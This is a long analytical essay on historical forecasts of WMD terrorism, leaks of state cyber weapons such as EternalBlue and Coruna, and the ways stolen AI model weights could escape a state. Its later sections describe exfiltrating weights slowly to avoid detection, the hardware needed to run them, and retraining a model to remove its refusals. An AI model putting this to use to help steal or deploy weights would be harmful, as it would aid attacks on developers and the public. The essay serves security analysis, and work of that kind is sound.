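None of the four had happened by 2024, according to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), a Johns Hopkins University study. The chemical question is debatable. Insurgents in Iraq blew up lorries carrying chlorine in 2007 and killed dozens of people, but the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths. The sarin attack on Ghouta in 2013 killed far more, but Assad's government carried it out.

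Other forecasts were gloomier. In 2007 Richard Garwin, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, though he said it could be 10%. Jeffrey Lewis replied on his blog, Arms Control Wonk (2007), that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% in ten years, and that he would have said a tenth of Garwin's figure. Experts were also wrong about the risk of another attack on the scale of 2001. John Mueller, an American political scientist who has long argued that such fears are overblown, wrote in The National Interest that 79% of one panel had thought such an attack likely or certain in the United States by the end of 2011.

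### What twenty quiet years can prove

A 29% forecast can be right even if the event doesn't happen, so a fairer test is how surprising the absence of attacks would be if each forecast had been right. The table assumes that the risk stayed the same from one decade to the next. Only Allison explicitly renewed his forecast, and Garwin's covered a single year, so the last column extends every forecast except Allison's beyond its original period.

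| Forecast of a nuclear attack | Chance in ten years | Chance of twenty quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Garwin, 20% a year | 89% | 1% |
| Allison, 51% a decade | 51% | 24% |
| Lugar's respondents, average | 29% | 50% |
| Lugar's respondents, median | 20% | 64% |
| Lewis, 2% a year | 18% | 67% |

Garwin's figure is almost certainly too high for the period as a whole. The record doesn't show which of the lower figures is right, and it is also consistent with a risk close to zero.

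Allison defends his estimate of a 51% risk per decade by comparing it to a slightly weighted coin. He argues that one toss landing tails is very little evidence against it, and that it would take a lifetime of quiet decades to show he was wrong. Two quiet decades don't refute him, but they should lower our confidence in his estimate. Suppose someone in 2004 thought the true risk was equally likely to be Allison's 51% a decade or a sceptic's 1%. Two quiet decades have a probability of 0.49², or 24%, on the first view and 0.99², or 98%, on the second. That person should now give Allison's view a probability of 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.98), or about 20%.

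A better defence is that the forecast in his book applied only if governments carried on as before. They did not do so after 2004, so the forecast was never really tested. But his bets had no such condition, and he made his second forecast after considering everything governments had done since the first.

Booker and colleagues did a similar calculation for Lugar's respondents, treating the spread of answers as a starting belief and updating it for one decade without an attack. The average fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%. By the same formula, a second decade without an attack lowers it to about 19%. They offered their calculation only as an illustration, because they doubted that the survey was good enough to serve as a starting point. Many respondents, for example, seem to have answered exactly 50%, which people often do when they don't know. Lugar had warned that the survey was not a scientific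 poll, but 105 of the 119 later documents that Booker and colleagues found citing it used it without serious criticism.

The experts' forecasts look worse when the four questions are taken together. If the four risks were independent, the average estimates implied about a 20% chance that none of the attacks would happen in ten years. Lugar's combined figure implied 30%. The group was probably too pessimistic, though we can't tell by how much from two decades without such an attack.

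### Four times when help arrived

State expertise or material did sometimes reach people willing to kill indiscriminately. The first of four such cases is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the Tokyo subway attack. It opened a Moscow branch in 1992, when Russian salaries were collapsing, and claimed more followers in Russia than in Japan. It had money and access to senior officials, and it bought a large Russian helicopter. According to the National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024), it repeatedly tried and failed to mine uranium, hire Russian nuclear scientists and buy Russian nuclear technology.

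Aum Shinrikyo may have got its sarin production method from Russia. A senior member testified that the sect had paid Oleg Lobov, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, for it. Lobov denied the claim, which remains unproven. The sect's own members made the sarin, and its chief chemist had trained at a Japanese university. They killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 in the Tokyo subway the following March, and injured thousands. They had made the subway batch in a hurry because they expected a police raid. The sect also released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993, but the strain was harmless.

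The second case is a meeting in Afghanistan in August 2001, when two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, talked with al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, about nuclear weapons. Mahmood had worked on uranium enrichment and reactors, and Majeed on nuclear fuel. Neither is known to have designed a bomb. Mahmood's son said his father told bin Laden that building one was not easy. Pakistan detained both men that October, after the September 11 attacks, but never tried them. By the end of the year al-Qaeda had lost its Afghan bases to the American invasion. Bin Laden got advice from the meeting but no material, and it led to no known casualties.

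Islamic State had much more to work with. It had money, recruits from Saddam Hussein's old chemical weapons programme and, for three years, control of Mosul, a city with a large university. American commanders identified one recruit as Abu Malik, who had worked at Iraq's main production plant and joined al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch in 2005. An air strike killed him in January 2015. The group used chlorine and home-made mustard agent dozens of times in Iraq and Syria. Most of its known mustard attacks came after his death, so his colleagues either had learned enough from him or had not depended on him. One of the worst chemical attacks hit the Iraqi town of Taza in March 2016, where officials reported that a three-year-old girl had died and hundreds of people were hurt. The group's rifles and car bombs killed far more people than its chemicals did.

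The fourth case had no foreign buyer or collapsing state. In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him. A scientific panel reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence fitted the FBI's account but could not prove it by itself.

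If the FBI was right, the state supplied almost everything needed for the letters, including the strain, the training and the laboratory. Ivins would have been the thief, the recipient and the expert, so nobody had to pass on knowledge or find a buyer. The other three recipients had to learn what the state's experts knew, and none got very far. Only Aum killed more people than the letters did, and it relied mainly on its own staff. None of the cases involved weapons or material known to have come from the Soviet arsenal.

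### Was the fear exaggerated?

*How Dangerous?* (Gavin 2020) places the fear of nuclear terrorism in a long series of nuclear predictions that did not come true. From about 1947, many people thought a nuclear world war was almost inevitable. When that fear eased, officials expected the bomb to spread to dozens of irresponsible states. Later, some leading experts thought a terrorist nuclear explosion on American soil was nearly certain. Gavin, a historian, thinks people should be much humbler about their ability to predict nuclear politics.

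Mueller goes further. He thinks that there are probably no loose nukes, that there is no true black market in bomb material, and that al-Qaeda made almost no progress towards a bomb. He lists twenty obstacles a group would have to overcome, from finding a corrupt insider to setting off the finished device. Even with a one-in-three chance at each, the group's chance of overcoming all twenty would be less than one in three billion.

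That number depends on treating the obstacles as independent. A group that gets past the first ten has shown that it is rich, patient and able to keep secrets, which should improve its chances at the rest. Suppose that only one group in a hundred is that competent, and that it has a 90% chance at each step. Its chance of success is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the chance for a group picked at random is about one in 800. These figures are invented, as is Mueller's one in three, but changing the assumption makes success about four million times more likely. His list explains why most groups would give up early, but it is much weaker evidence that the best-organised group in a generation would fail.

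Mueller's opponents concede part of his case. Joseph Cirincione, an arms-control analyst and one of Lugar's respondents, replied to Mueller in The National Interest but agreed that experts and reporters very often hype dangers and that this alarm does harm. Allison admits that he may have slipped from analysis into advocacy, but argues that it hardly matters whether the true figure is 51% or 15%, because the consequences would be devastating and preventing them is cheap.

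This argument works for locks and fences. If there is a 1% chance each decade of a bomb killing 100,000 people, the expected loss is 100 lives a year. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so removing the risk completely would be worth about $1 billion a year. The US Energy Department's programme for securing nuclear material averaged $290 million a year. But the argument doesn't work for every policy that fear made possible. Gavin thinks that fear of rogue states and terrorists getting the bomb largely drove the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which killed a great many people and cost vastly more than securing nuclear material. So the people who exaggerated the risk may have been right to want better security and still have done great harm.

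### Did anyone want these weapons?

Exaggeration explains why the forecasts were wrong, but not why the true risk was low. One possible reason is that terrorists weren't very interested in such attacks. Most armed groups want territory, recruits or concessions, and a massacre with a nuclear bomb would endanger all three.

A few groups were clearly interested in nuclear weapons. The official commission on the attacks of September 2001 found that al-Qaeda had tried for at least ten years to acquire or make them (quoted on Meet the Press, 2005). Aum tried in the same decade. Someone also sent teams to watch Russian warhead stores in 2001. But these are very few cases among the hundreds of terrorist groups active since 1991.

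The failure of the dirty-bomb forecast is more revealing because difficulty and tight security can't fully explain it. Lugar's respondents had good reason to think a dirty bomb was the most likely of the four attacks, because thieves steal radioactive sources from industry and hospitals every year and a dirty bomb is much simpler than a nuclear one. Yet nobody has carried out such an attack on a city. Islamic State controlled a college in Mosul that had powerful radioactive sources from cancer-treatment machines, but Iraqi forces found them untouched when they retook the city in 2017. The group may not have known what it had or may have been afraid to handle it, but either way it was not trying hard to get material for a dirty bomb.

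Allison asks more broadly why no group killed more than a hundred people in the United States between 2001 and 2017, when rifles, lorries and crowds were everywhere. He thinks that American wars in Muslim countries had given many more people a motive. He answers that terrorists are bad at organisation, which he calls their "Achilles' heel". He regards Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 2001 attacks, as exceptional, and suggests that al-Qaeda's later advances in bomb-making came from a single man. If competent people were that scarce, this could explain why there were so few large attacks of any kind, including attacks with weapons that nobody had to steal from a state.

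Groups elsewhere carried out very large attacks with guns and ordinary explosives, including the Madrid train bombings of 2004 and the Paris attacks of 2015. This suggests that capable groups had a cheaper and more reliable way to kill, so the absence of attacks with leaked weapons could reflect either a lack of interest or a lack of skill.

### Could they find a seller, and could they build it?

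Most of Lugar's respondents expected terrorists to get nuclear weapons or material by buying them on the black market. The known sellers struggled to find buyers. Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kg of uranium but had no customer, and the buyers in the Munich plutonium case were German undercover agents. Only the Moldovan case of 2011 seems to have had a real buyer. Aum's failure is stronger evidence that buyers and sellers rarely made deals, because Aum was rich and was trying to buy in Moscow while thieves were carrying uranium out of Russian factories. Probably some sellers never met Aum, and some of the people it approached refused. Seizure records don't include deals that nobody discovered.

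If a deal had gone through, the buyers would still have had to build the weapon. The evidence for this barrier is strongest for chemical weapons, which two groups made and used. Aum had trained chemists, a factory and plenty of money, and killed about 21 people in its two main attacks. Islamic State had former state chemists and a university, but made only a crude agent that killed few people. By comparison, Assad's army killed more than 1,000 people in one night at Ghouta, by the American count. These results fit the research on tacit knowledge. Police raids and air strikes also left the groups less time to practice.

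The nuclear evidence is weaker because nobody got far enough to test whether they could build a bomb. The known thefts may not have added up to enough material for one. We therefore don't know how a well-organised group would have done with 30 kg of highly enriched uranium. Of Lugar's respondents, 55% thought terrorists were more likely to build a weapon and 45% thought they were more likely to get a finished one, which suggests that many did not see building one as an overwhelming obstacle.

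### How much credit should security get?

In December 1991 the US Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their nuclear weapons, as many as 250 could escape. Allison notes that nobody has found a loose one since, and gives much of the credit to American and Russian cooperation. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) also calls the Nunn-Lugar programme an important contribution to reducing the risk of terrorism.

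The programme's timing limits how much it can explain. The Soviet army had already removed its tactical nuclear weapons from most of the outlying republics before Congress passed the law. The largest known uranium thefts and Aum Shinrikyo's buying trips to Russia also came before the Americans had done much work at Russian factories. If terrorists had been ready to buy material and able to build a weapon in 1993, the security improvements would have come too late.

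Nuclear material had been poorly guarded before without disaster. In the 1960s a private American plant at West Valley, New York, held enough separated plutonium for many bombs, with one guard by day and none at night. An American veteran of nuclear security told Bunn that the only reason the United States had not lost a weapon before 1973 was that nobody had tried to take one. The same may have been true of much of Russia in the early 1990s.

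Security deserves more credit for later years. Allison counts 52 countries with weapons-usable nuclear material in 1991, 38 in 2009 and 24 by 2016. Ukraine gave up the last of its stock, enough for about 15 bombs, by 2012. Two years later Russia seized Crimea, including Sevastopol, where some of the material had been, and armed separatists took over government buildings in the east. Allison writes that these groups would now have the means to make bombs if the material had stayed. That is too strong, because Sevastopol fell to Russia, which already had plenty of uranium, and Ukraine kept control of Kharkiv, the other site he names. But nobody could have known in 2012 which cities would be safe. Syria's declared chemicals had also left the country when Islamic State overran army bases in 2014, so the group had to make its own.

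Governments also attacked the people who might have used the weapons. American forces destroyed al-Qaeda's camps within months of bin Laden's talk with the two scientists and later killed or captured most of its leaders. This probably mattered more than physical security at weapons sites, because al-Qaeda was the group that both wanted such weapons and, for a time, had a safe place to work on them. But these attacks on al-Qaeda can't explain why terrorists didn't use leaked weapons before 2001.

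Luck accounts for whatever the other explanations do not. If the risk of a nuclear attack had been 2% in every year since the Soviet Union dissolved, the chance of no attack in 35 years would be 0.98³⁵, or 49%. The absence of an attack is therefore only weak evidence that the danger was small.

### Which barriers would a stolen file meet?

The absence of attacks could mean that few holders of leaked weapons wanted to use them, or that few were able to. Suppose that each time a leaked capability reaches a new holder, the chance of an attack is one in 1,000. That could be because half of holders are able to attack but only one in 500 wants to, or because half want to but only one in 500 is able. If a new capability could be used by anyone who held it, the risk would only double in the first case, to one in 500, but would rise to one in two in the second.

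The past cases suggest that both were scarce, since few groups tried and all of those that did were short of skill. A digital weapon that was easy to use would therefore make an attack considerably more likely, though not nearly as likely as in the second example. Stolen AI weights would not necessarily be easy to use, because a model can explain a procedure but can't supply the manual skill or materials, though software that attacks computers needs neither.

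Several of the other barriers exist only for physical things. Fences and radiation detectors stop uranium at a gate or a border, and a thief has to hide the metal, carry it and hand it to a buyer who may be an undercover police officer. Someone with a stolen file can send it across a border over the internet, and he doesn't need a buyer because he can publish it for strangers to download. Removing weapons material from a dangerous country worked in Ukraine and Syria, but removing a file would do nothing about copies that had already left.

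Lack of interest in mass killing would protect us from stolen weights as well as from bombs, because it depends on people and not on the weapon. Police work against the groups that are interested would also protect us from both, and the shortage of capable organisers that Allison describes would help to some extent. But each extra copy of the weights adds another person who might be an exception, so even the barriers that carry over best weaken as more people hold a copy.

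## How have states lost control of their cyber weapons?

Cyber weapons are the closest precedent for stolen AI weights, because both are files that a thief can copy and send anywhere. Many cyber weapons rely on exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw in a program to get into a computer or phone. An exploit works best while the program's maker doesn't know about the flaw, so intelligence agencies that discover flaws often keep them secret. Since 2016 the public has learned that the US National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and a defence contractor lost tools. Other governments may have had similar losses, but the best-documented cases are American.

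### The Shadow Brokers

In the summer of 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tweeted a link to an auction invitation and tagged several news organisations. The auction was for hacking tools from the "Equation Group", researchers' name for an operation they believed belonged to the NSA. The Shadow Brokers gave away some tools as a sample and wanted at least a million bitcoin for the rest, according to *Shadow Brokers*, an article in the Swedish business publication Dagens PS. That was more than $500 million at the time.

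The hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers put up for auction were real, although the offer looked like a joke. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Hakerzy widma. Zagadka cyberbezpieczeństwa, której nikt nie rozwiązał*, security specialists found the tools extremely advanced, and some had the same names as programs in the NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The auction was probably a hoax, since the group published many of the tools itself within months.

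The security expert Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools*, thought that the thieves took the files in 2013 and kept them secret for three years. The Shadow Brokers said that their Windows tools came from a 2013 NSA disk, according to the emptywheel blog post *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to “Fish DOD with Dynamite”*. The group named those tools in January 2017, Microsoft patched the flaws in March, and the group published the tools on 14 April. The most important was EternalBlue, which could break into Windows computers over a network without anyone clicking on anything.

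Accounts differ on whether the NSA warned Microsoft. Dagens PS reports that it did not, but Schneier (2017) wrote in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* that it did, months before the release. The agency probably kept the flaw to itself while it was using EternalBlue and told Microsoft once it feared that someone else had the tool. The emptywheel post points out that if the thieves had it from 2013, they could have used it against the US Department of Defense for more than three years. The NSA's secrecy left its own government's computers open to anyone who stole the exploit.

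Fifteen months into their investigation of the Shadow Brokers, the NSA and the FBI still didn't know whether they were looking for a hacker, an insider or both, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by the security company Sophos (2017). The authorities had arrested three employees since 2015 for taking classified files. Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor, came under suspicion, but the group kept posting while he was in custody, according to *Izveli pljačku stoljeća, ismijali špijune i nestali* on the Croatian site tportal.

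Many security experts suspect that Russian intelligence was behind the releases. Schneier also thought it was probably Russia, and read the first release as a warning to the Obama administration not to punish Moscow for hacking the Democratic Party. He doubted that a spy inside the NSA was still at large, because no government would publish an agent's material while the agent was in danger. That argument assumes that a government was behind the releases. Former NSA employees have told reporters that they suspect a current or former colleague. Ten years later, nobody has publicly proved who the group is, and prosecutors have charged nobody with the releases.

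### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017, 28 days after the group published EternalBlue, a program called WannaCry began locking computers around the world and demanding $300 in bitcoin. It used EternalBlue to spread by itself from one machine to the next. Dagens PS reports that it reached 200,000 computers in 150 countries in less than a day and cost up to $4 billion. British hospitals cancelled operations and diverted ambulances. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. A young British researcher stopped the outbreak when he registered a web address he had found in the code, which cost him about $10 and turned out to trigger an off switch.

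NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian hackers hid it in an update to accounting software that most companies in Ukraine used, and it spread through those companies' networks to their offices abroad. The shipping company Maersk lost the data on 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and dock workers kept track of containers with pen and paper. The American drug maker Merck had to buy flu vaccine from competitors. tportal reports estimated total damage of about $10 billion.

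The NSA leak accounts for only part of that cost. NotPetya got into Ukrainian companies through the accounting software, not EternalBlue, and it could also spread using passwords it collected from infected machines. Russia would probably have attacked Ukraine with something else if the Shadow Brokers had never existed. WannaCry depended much more heavily on the leaked exploit.

Victims of both attacks could have protected themselves against EternalBlue because Microsoft had already released a patch. The NSA's tools were still useful for attacking people who hadn't updated their computers, though Sophos writes that the releases had made them worthless to the agency.

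### Vault 7

On 7 March 2017, between the Shadow Brokers' January and April posts, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. According to Fortune (2024), the documents showed how the CIA broke into Apple and Android phones and that it had tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices.

Joshua Schulte, a software engineer in the CIA unit that built the tools, leaked them. Nextgov's *Ex-CIA officer and WikiLeaks source sentenced to 40 years for largest breach* (2024) describes how he abused his administrator privileges and secretly sent the files to WikiLeaks in 2016. Jurors at his first trial couldn't agree on the main charges, but a second jury convicted him in July 2022. On 1 February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, most of it for the leak. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte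 Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* lists his offences as espionage, computer hacking, contempt of court, lying to the FBI and child pornography.

The CIA's own *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which the agency released with many passages blacked out, describes a development network on which people shared administrator passwords, nothing effective stopped them from using portable drives, and old files stayed available indefinitely. The CIA had not walled off most of its sensitive cyber weapons from staff who didn't need them, and it had missed warning signs about one or more people with access.

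The network had nevertheless passed its security certification and met every requirement the agency set at the time. The investigators blamed a culture that put building weapons ahead of protecting them.

Because nobody was monitoring what users did, the CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The investigators admitted that if the thief had worked for a foreign state and published nothing, the agency might still not have known. They could only narrow the amount he took to between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

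The investigators had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never got the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of all the tools. The folder was better protected, and WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools even though Gold held newer ones. The folder was also several terabytes, about as large as a leading AI model, which made it harder to take. This last reason is weak if the thief took as much as 34 terabytes, the investigators' upper estimate.

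By the time of the review, WikiLeaks had published mostly manuals and limited amounts of source code, which probably explains why no attack comparable to WannaCry followed. The CIA still had to assume that foreign governments could recognise its methods. The judge said at Schulte's sentencing, "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage."

### A contractor's tools on the open market

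Governments also buy hacking tools from private companies, so the tools can leak from more places. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, the hacking division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Over three years he stole eight exploit components meant only for the US government and selected allies, and sold them to a Russian broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, published in February 2026, puts the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and the company's loss at $35 million.

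The broker publicly advertised that it resold exploits, and its customers included the Russian government. Williams's contracts with the broker included further payments for technical support. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026) identifies the firm as Operation Zero. The US Treasury sanctioned the firm the day Williams was sentenced, and said that Operation Zero had passed the tools to "at least one unauthorized user".

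A week later Google described an iPhone hacking kit whose developers had called it Coruna. It contained 23 exploits and worked on phones with software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three sets of users in 2025:

- In February a customer of a surveillance company used parts of it against selected targets.
- In the summer suspected Russian spies planted it on Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only chosen iPhone users from one area.
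- By the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial websites against any vulnerable iPhone that visited, to steal cryptocurrency.

Google couldn't tell how the kit had moved between its users, but suspected that a market in second-hand exploits was involved. Skye Jacobs reported in *Leaked government-grade iPhone hacking tools now used to steal crypto and data* that iVerify, a phone security company, estimated the kit had infected tens of thousands of phones.

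The evidence that Coruna began as an American government tool is good but not conclusive. Two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had built at least part of it. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify and a former NSA employee, thought the code resembled modules that others had publicly linked to the US government. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, quotes Cole calling it the first example his company had seen of very likely American government tools "spinning out of control". Nobody has shown that Coruna was among the things Williams sold, and according to Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch*, it is still unclear how it leaked.

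Criminals continued to use Coruna after it became public. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to a criminal operation that ran between May and November 2026 and targeted people in over 47 countries. The operation used kits from the Coruna and DarkSword families. A person with an out-of-date iPhone could lose passwords, messages and photographs by opening a page from one of the advertisements.

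### How leaked code differs from leaked material

None of these losses required a state to collapse. The United States was rich and stable and paid its staff, and Williams spent his proceeds on holidays, watches and a house. The earlier apparent theft of uranium from NUMEC also happened without a collapse. Stability did not protect the NSA's or the CIA's code, so a government can't count on its own stability to protect its code.

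Theft of a cyber weapon is also harder to detect than theft of uranium. Operators of a uranium plant can weigh their stock to find a loss, but nothing goes missing when a file is copied, so its owner needs a record of who opened or moved it. The CIA did not keep adequate records of this on its development network.

Stolen code is easier to sell and use than stolen nuclear material. Leonid Smirnov had no buyer for the uranium he stole, while Williams had a buyer that advertised. Leaked exploits were also useful to recipients who didn't want mass killing. They helped North Korea, Russia and ordinary thieves with the spying, sabotage and theft they were already doing.

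Recipients of these tools also needed less help than a state that hired one of the Soviet biologists would have. North Korea's hackers took four weeks to turn a published exploit into a worldwide attack. De Tomas Colatin records in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* that others altered a different Shadow Brokers tool to work on newer Cisco equipment than it was designed for. The group behind the Chinese scam sites may not have understood Coruna very well, since it once released the debugging version by mistake, exposing all the exploits and their internal names. Skill still mattered, though, since the Russian broker agreed to pay Williams for support.

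The target of a cyber weapon, unlike the target of a warhead, can also copy the weapon after an attack, because the code has to run on the target's machine. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Chinese hackers had used versions of NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the hackers had probably captured the code during an NSA attack, although commenters on Schneier (2019), *Leaked NSA Hacking Tools*, also suggested theft.

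Police recovered Smirnov's uranium, but nobody has recovered any of this code in the same way. The court that could take Williams's house had no way to take back the exploits. The owner of a stolen exploit can instead tell the software's maker about the flaw. The resulting patch disables every copy of the exploit on updated machines, including copies the owner has never traced. It also disables the owner's own copy on those machines, which gives an agency a reason to delay. The CIA had not even prepared packages to limit the damage if its tools became public.

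Patches work only where people install them, and many people don't:

| Exploit | Patch available | Later use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | 14 March 2017 | WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | 59 days |
| EternalBlue | 14 March 2017 | NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | 105 days |
| A browser exploit in Coruna | 22 January 2024 | Surveillance customer, February 2025 | About 13 months |
| The same browser exploit | 22 January 2024 | Chinese scam sites, end of 2025 | About 23 months |

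Google also warned that several groups now had advanced techniques from Coruna that they could combine with newly discovered flaws. Patching one flaw does not stop thieves from using what they learned from the code.

Still, every update reduces the number of machines that a stolen exploit can attack, and the latest iPhone software defeats Coruna completely. Nothing equivalent disables a leaked AI model. If someone used the model to find software flaws, developers could patch the ones they learned about, but the holder could keep using it to look for more.

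## How could stolen AI weights escape from the state that holds them?

Nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen a leading model's weights or then lost them. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, told a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports his warning that such insiders could take a model at any time. Nobody has verified his claim, which was about access rather than a theft that had already happened. Any account of how stolen weights could escape from a state therefore has to draw on how states have lost uranium, microbes, papers and code. That record suggests four routes: unpaid custodians could sell a copy, a faction could keep one for itself, a defector could take one abroad, or outsiders could break into the systems of a weakened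 state.

### Where the copies would sit

At least three organisations would probably hold copies of a stolen model. The intelligence service whose hackers took it would have the original download. A military laboratory might want its own copy, to study the model and train it to stop refusing requests. A computing centre would hold the copy that people used. Each would probably make backups, and many computing centres do so automatically, so the state's leaders might not know how many copies they had.

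A careful state could still limit access to a small number of people. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), RAND's Sella Nevo says that most staff at AI companies don't need to read the full weights to do their work. The same would be true of a state's analysts and hackers, who could send questions to a model kept in one building without having access to its weights. Only the engineers who ran or modified the model would need that access.

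Someone who stole the weights from a state would get more than the original thief did. Banerjee thinks that weights reveal a model's architecture but not much else about how its developer made it. By the time a state was using the model, its engineers would have written software to run it and would probably have stopped it from refusing requests. Anyone who copied their server would have a model that was ready to use.

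### How long it takes to copy

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as having about a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. If each parameter takes up 8 bits, a model of that size comes to:

1 trillion parameters × 8 bits = 8 trillion bits = 1 terabyte

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

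The stolen weights can fit on one portable drive. A fast but ordinary office connection can send them abroad in an afternoon, though a five-terabyte model would take about 11 hours.

Moving a terabyte out of a secure building quickly might set off an alarm, so a thief would do it slowly. The transfer would take about nine days at 10 million bits per second, or about three months at 1 million. Both are much shorter than the 14 months the SolarWinds attackers had before anyone detected them. Speed limits therefore protect a file only if somebody is monitoring the traffic, and a state in crisis may have nobody doing so.

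### What the recipient needs

Whoever receives the drive also needs chips to run the model. The weights have to fit in the chips' memory while the model runs, and Nvidia's H200, a chip for AI work, has 141 GB. A one-terabyte model therefore needs eight chips, which leaves 128 GB for the text the model is working on. Manufacturers sell eight such chips in a single server. A five-terabyte model would need about 36, connected by very fast links. Software for spreading a model across chips is free, and many engineers know how to use it because companies run published models the same way.

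Almost any government or rich organisation could run stolen weights. Aum Shinrikyo bought a helicopter and built a chemical factory, so it could have rented a server. The rental company would probably not notice, since many customers run published models of about the same size. Criminals can also break into other people's computers and use those. Jonathan Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes intruders who reached an AI company's development computers through a cloud provider and ran their own work on them. They also took datasets and other AI-related data, though the company did not say that they took weights.

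A cell of a few people would find it much harder to run the model themselves, but one capable sympathiser could run it and let them use it over the internet. A group that wants a uranium bomb, by contrast, has to have the metal and build the device, or find someone who will do both.

### Custodians who are no longer paid

If a government falls or runs out of money, the technicians at its computing centre may keep coming to work because they have nowhere better to go. One with administrator rights could copy the weights onto a drive, take it home and look for a buyer. The nearest case is Leonid Smirnov, who carried uranium home from a plant at Podolsk in 1992. He had to steal between 21 and 30 times and stay within the losses his plant expected. The technician would need to make only one copy, and nothing would be missing because the original weights would still be there.

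Selling the file would be harder than taking it. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay more than $100 million for a leading model, but doubts that the model would be worth that much. Banerjee also assumes that only countries in the race to build advanced AI would want one. The seller can't prove that he hasn't sold the same file to somebody else, so a buyer would have reason to offer less. He could then make more money from many cheap sales than from one expensive one, which would be worse for everybody else.

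Unlike Smirnov, however, he could turn to brokers who already deal in stolen exploits. The Russian firm that bought from Peter Williams advertised for business. A broker like that would know how to test a file and whom to offer it to.

### A faction that keeps a copy

When a government is about to change, officers in charge of a secret programme who fear prosecution might copy the weights, claim to have handed over or destroyed everything, and keep the copy to trade for immunity, money or a home abroad. South Africa's Project Coast is the closest precedent. Officials locked its disks in a safe, but some of its papers stayed at a private house, and years later a former manager, Daan Goosen, offered bacterial strains to the United States.

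A faction could also threaten to publish the weights unless it got what it wanted. One person with an internet connection could carry out the threat, so the government would have to take it seriously. But the faction would lose its leverage by publishing, which gives it a reason to hold back and to guard its copy from its own members. Publication becomes more likely if the group splits or its leader dies, because the copy may pass to someone with less reason to be careful.

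A faction that seized the whole intelligence service would not need to hide a copy of the weights. If a president regained control of his computing centre after three days, as Gorbachev regained control of the Soviet arsenal in August 1991, he could not tell whether anyone had copied the weights in the meantime.

### A defector with a drive

Ken Alibek's departure from Moscow is the best guide to how a defecting engineer would leave, and Edward Snowden's 2013 theft of NSA documents is the best guide to what he might take. The engineer could copy the model while he still has access, then leave on a trip his managers have approved.

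The consequences depend on where the defector takes the weights. If he took them to the United States, an American company would receive a copy of its own model and learn about the theft. That would be by far the best outcome, and most known defectors from weapons programmes did go to a rival government. A country with no advanced AI of its own would gain far more from the weights.

An engineer who had turned against his government might publish the stolen weights, as Joshua Schulte did when he sent the CIA's tools to WikiLeaks. He would not mind the embarrassment that his government would want to avoid. Banerjee thinks activists might also publish stolen weights because they believe in open software.

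After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data and monitored its staff for unusual behaviour, according to AI Frontiers. A two-person rule works while both people are loyal and someone checks that it is followed. During an upheaval, the second person may have stopped coming to work or may also want a copy of the weights.

### Intruders in a weakened network

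When a state is failing, staff leave, and those who stay stop installing updates and checking alarms. Criminals or a foreign intelligence service could then break into the computers that hold the model, find it and copy it out over several days. The closest precedent may be the Shadow Brokers' release of NSA hacking tools, but only if an outsider took them. Iraq in 2003 is a better guide to conditions in a failing state.

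The model's exposure depends on how the state uses it. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. A model that helped a state's hackers with live operations would therefore be at more risk than one on a separate network. Separation seems to help. In November 2026, intruders disrupted an unclassified network used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence but did not reach classified systems, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

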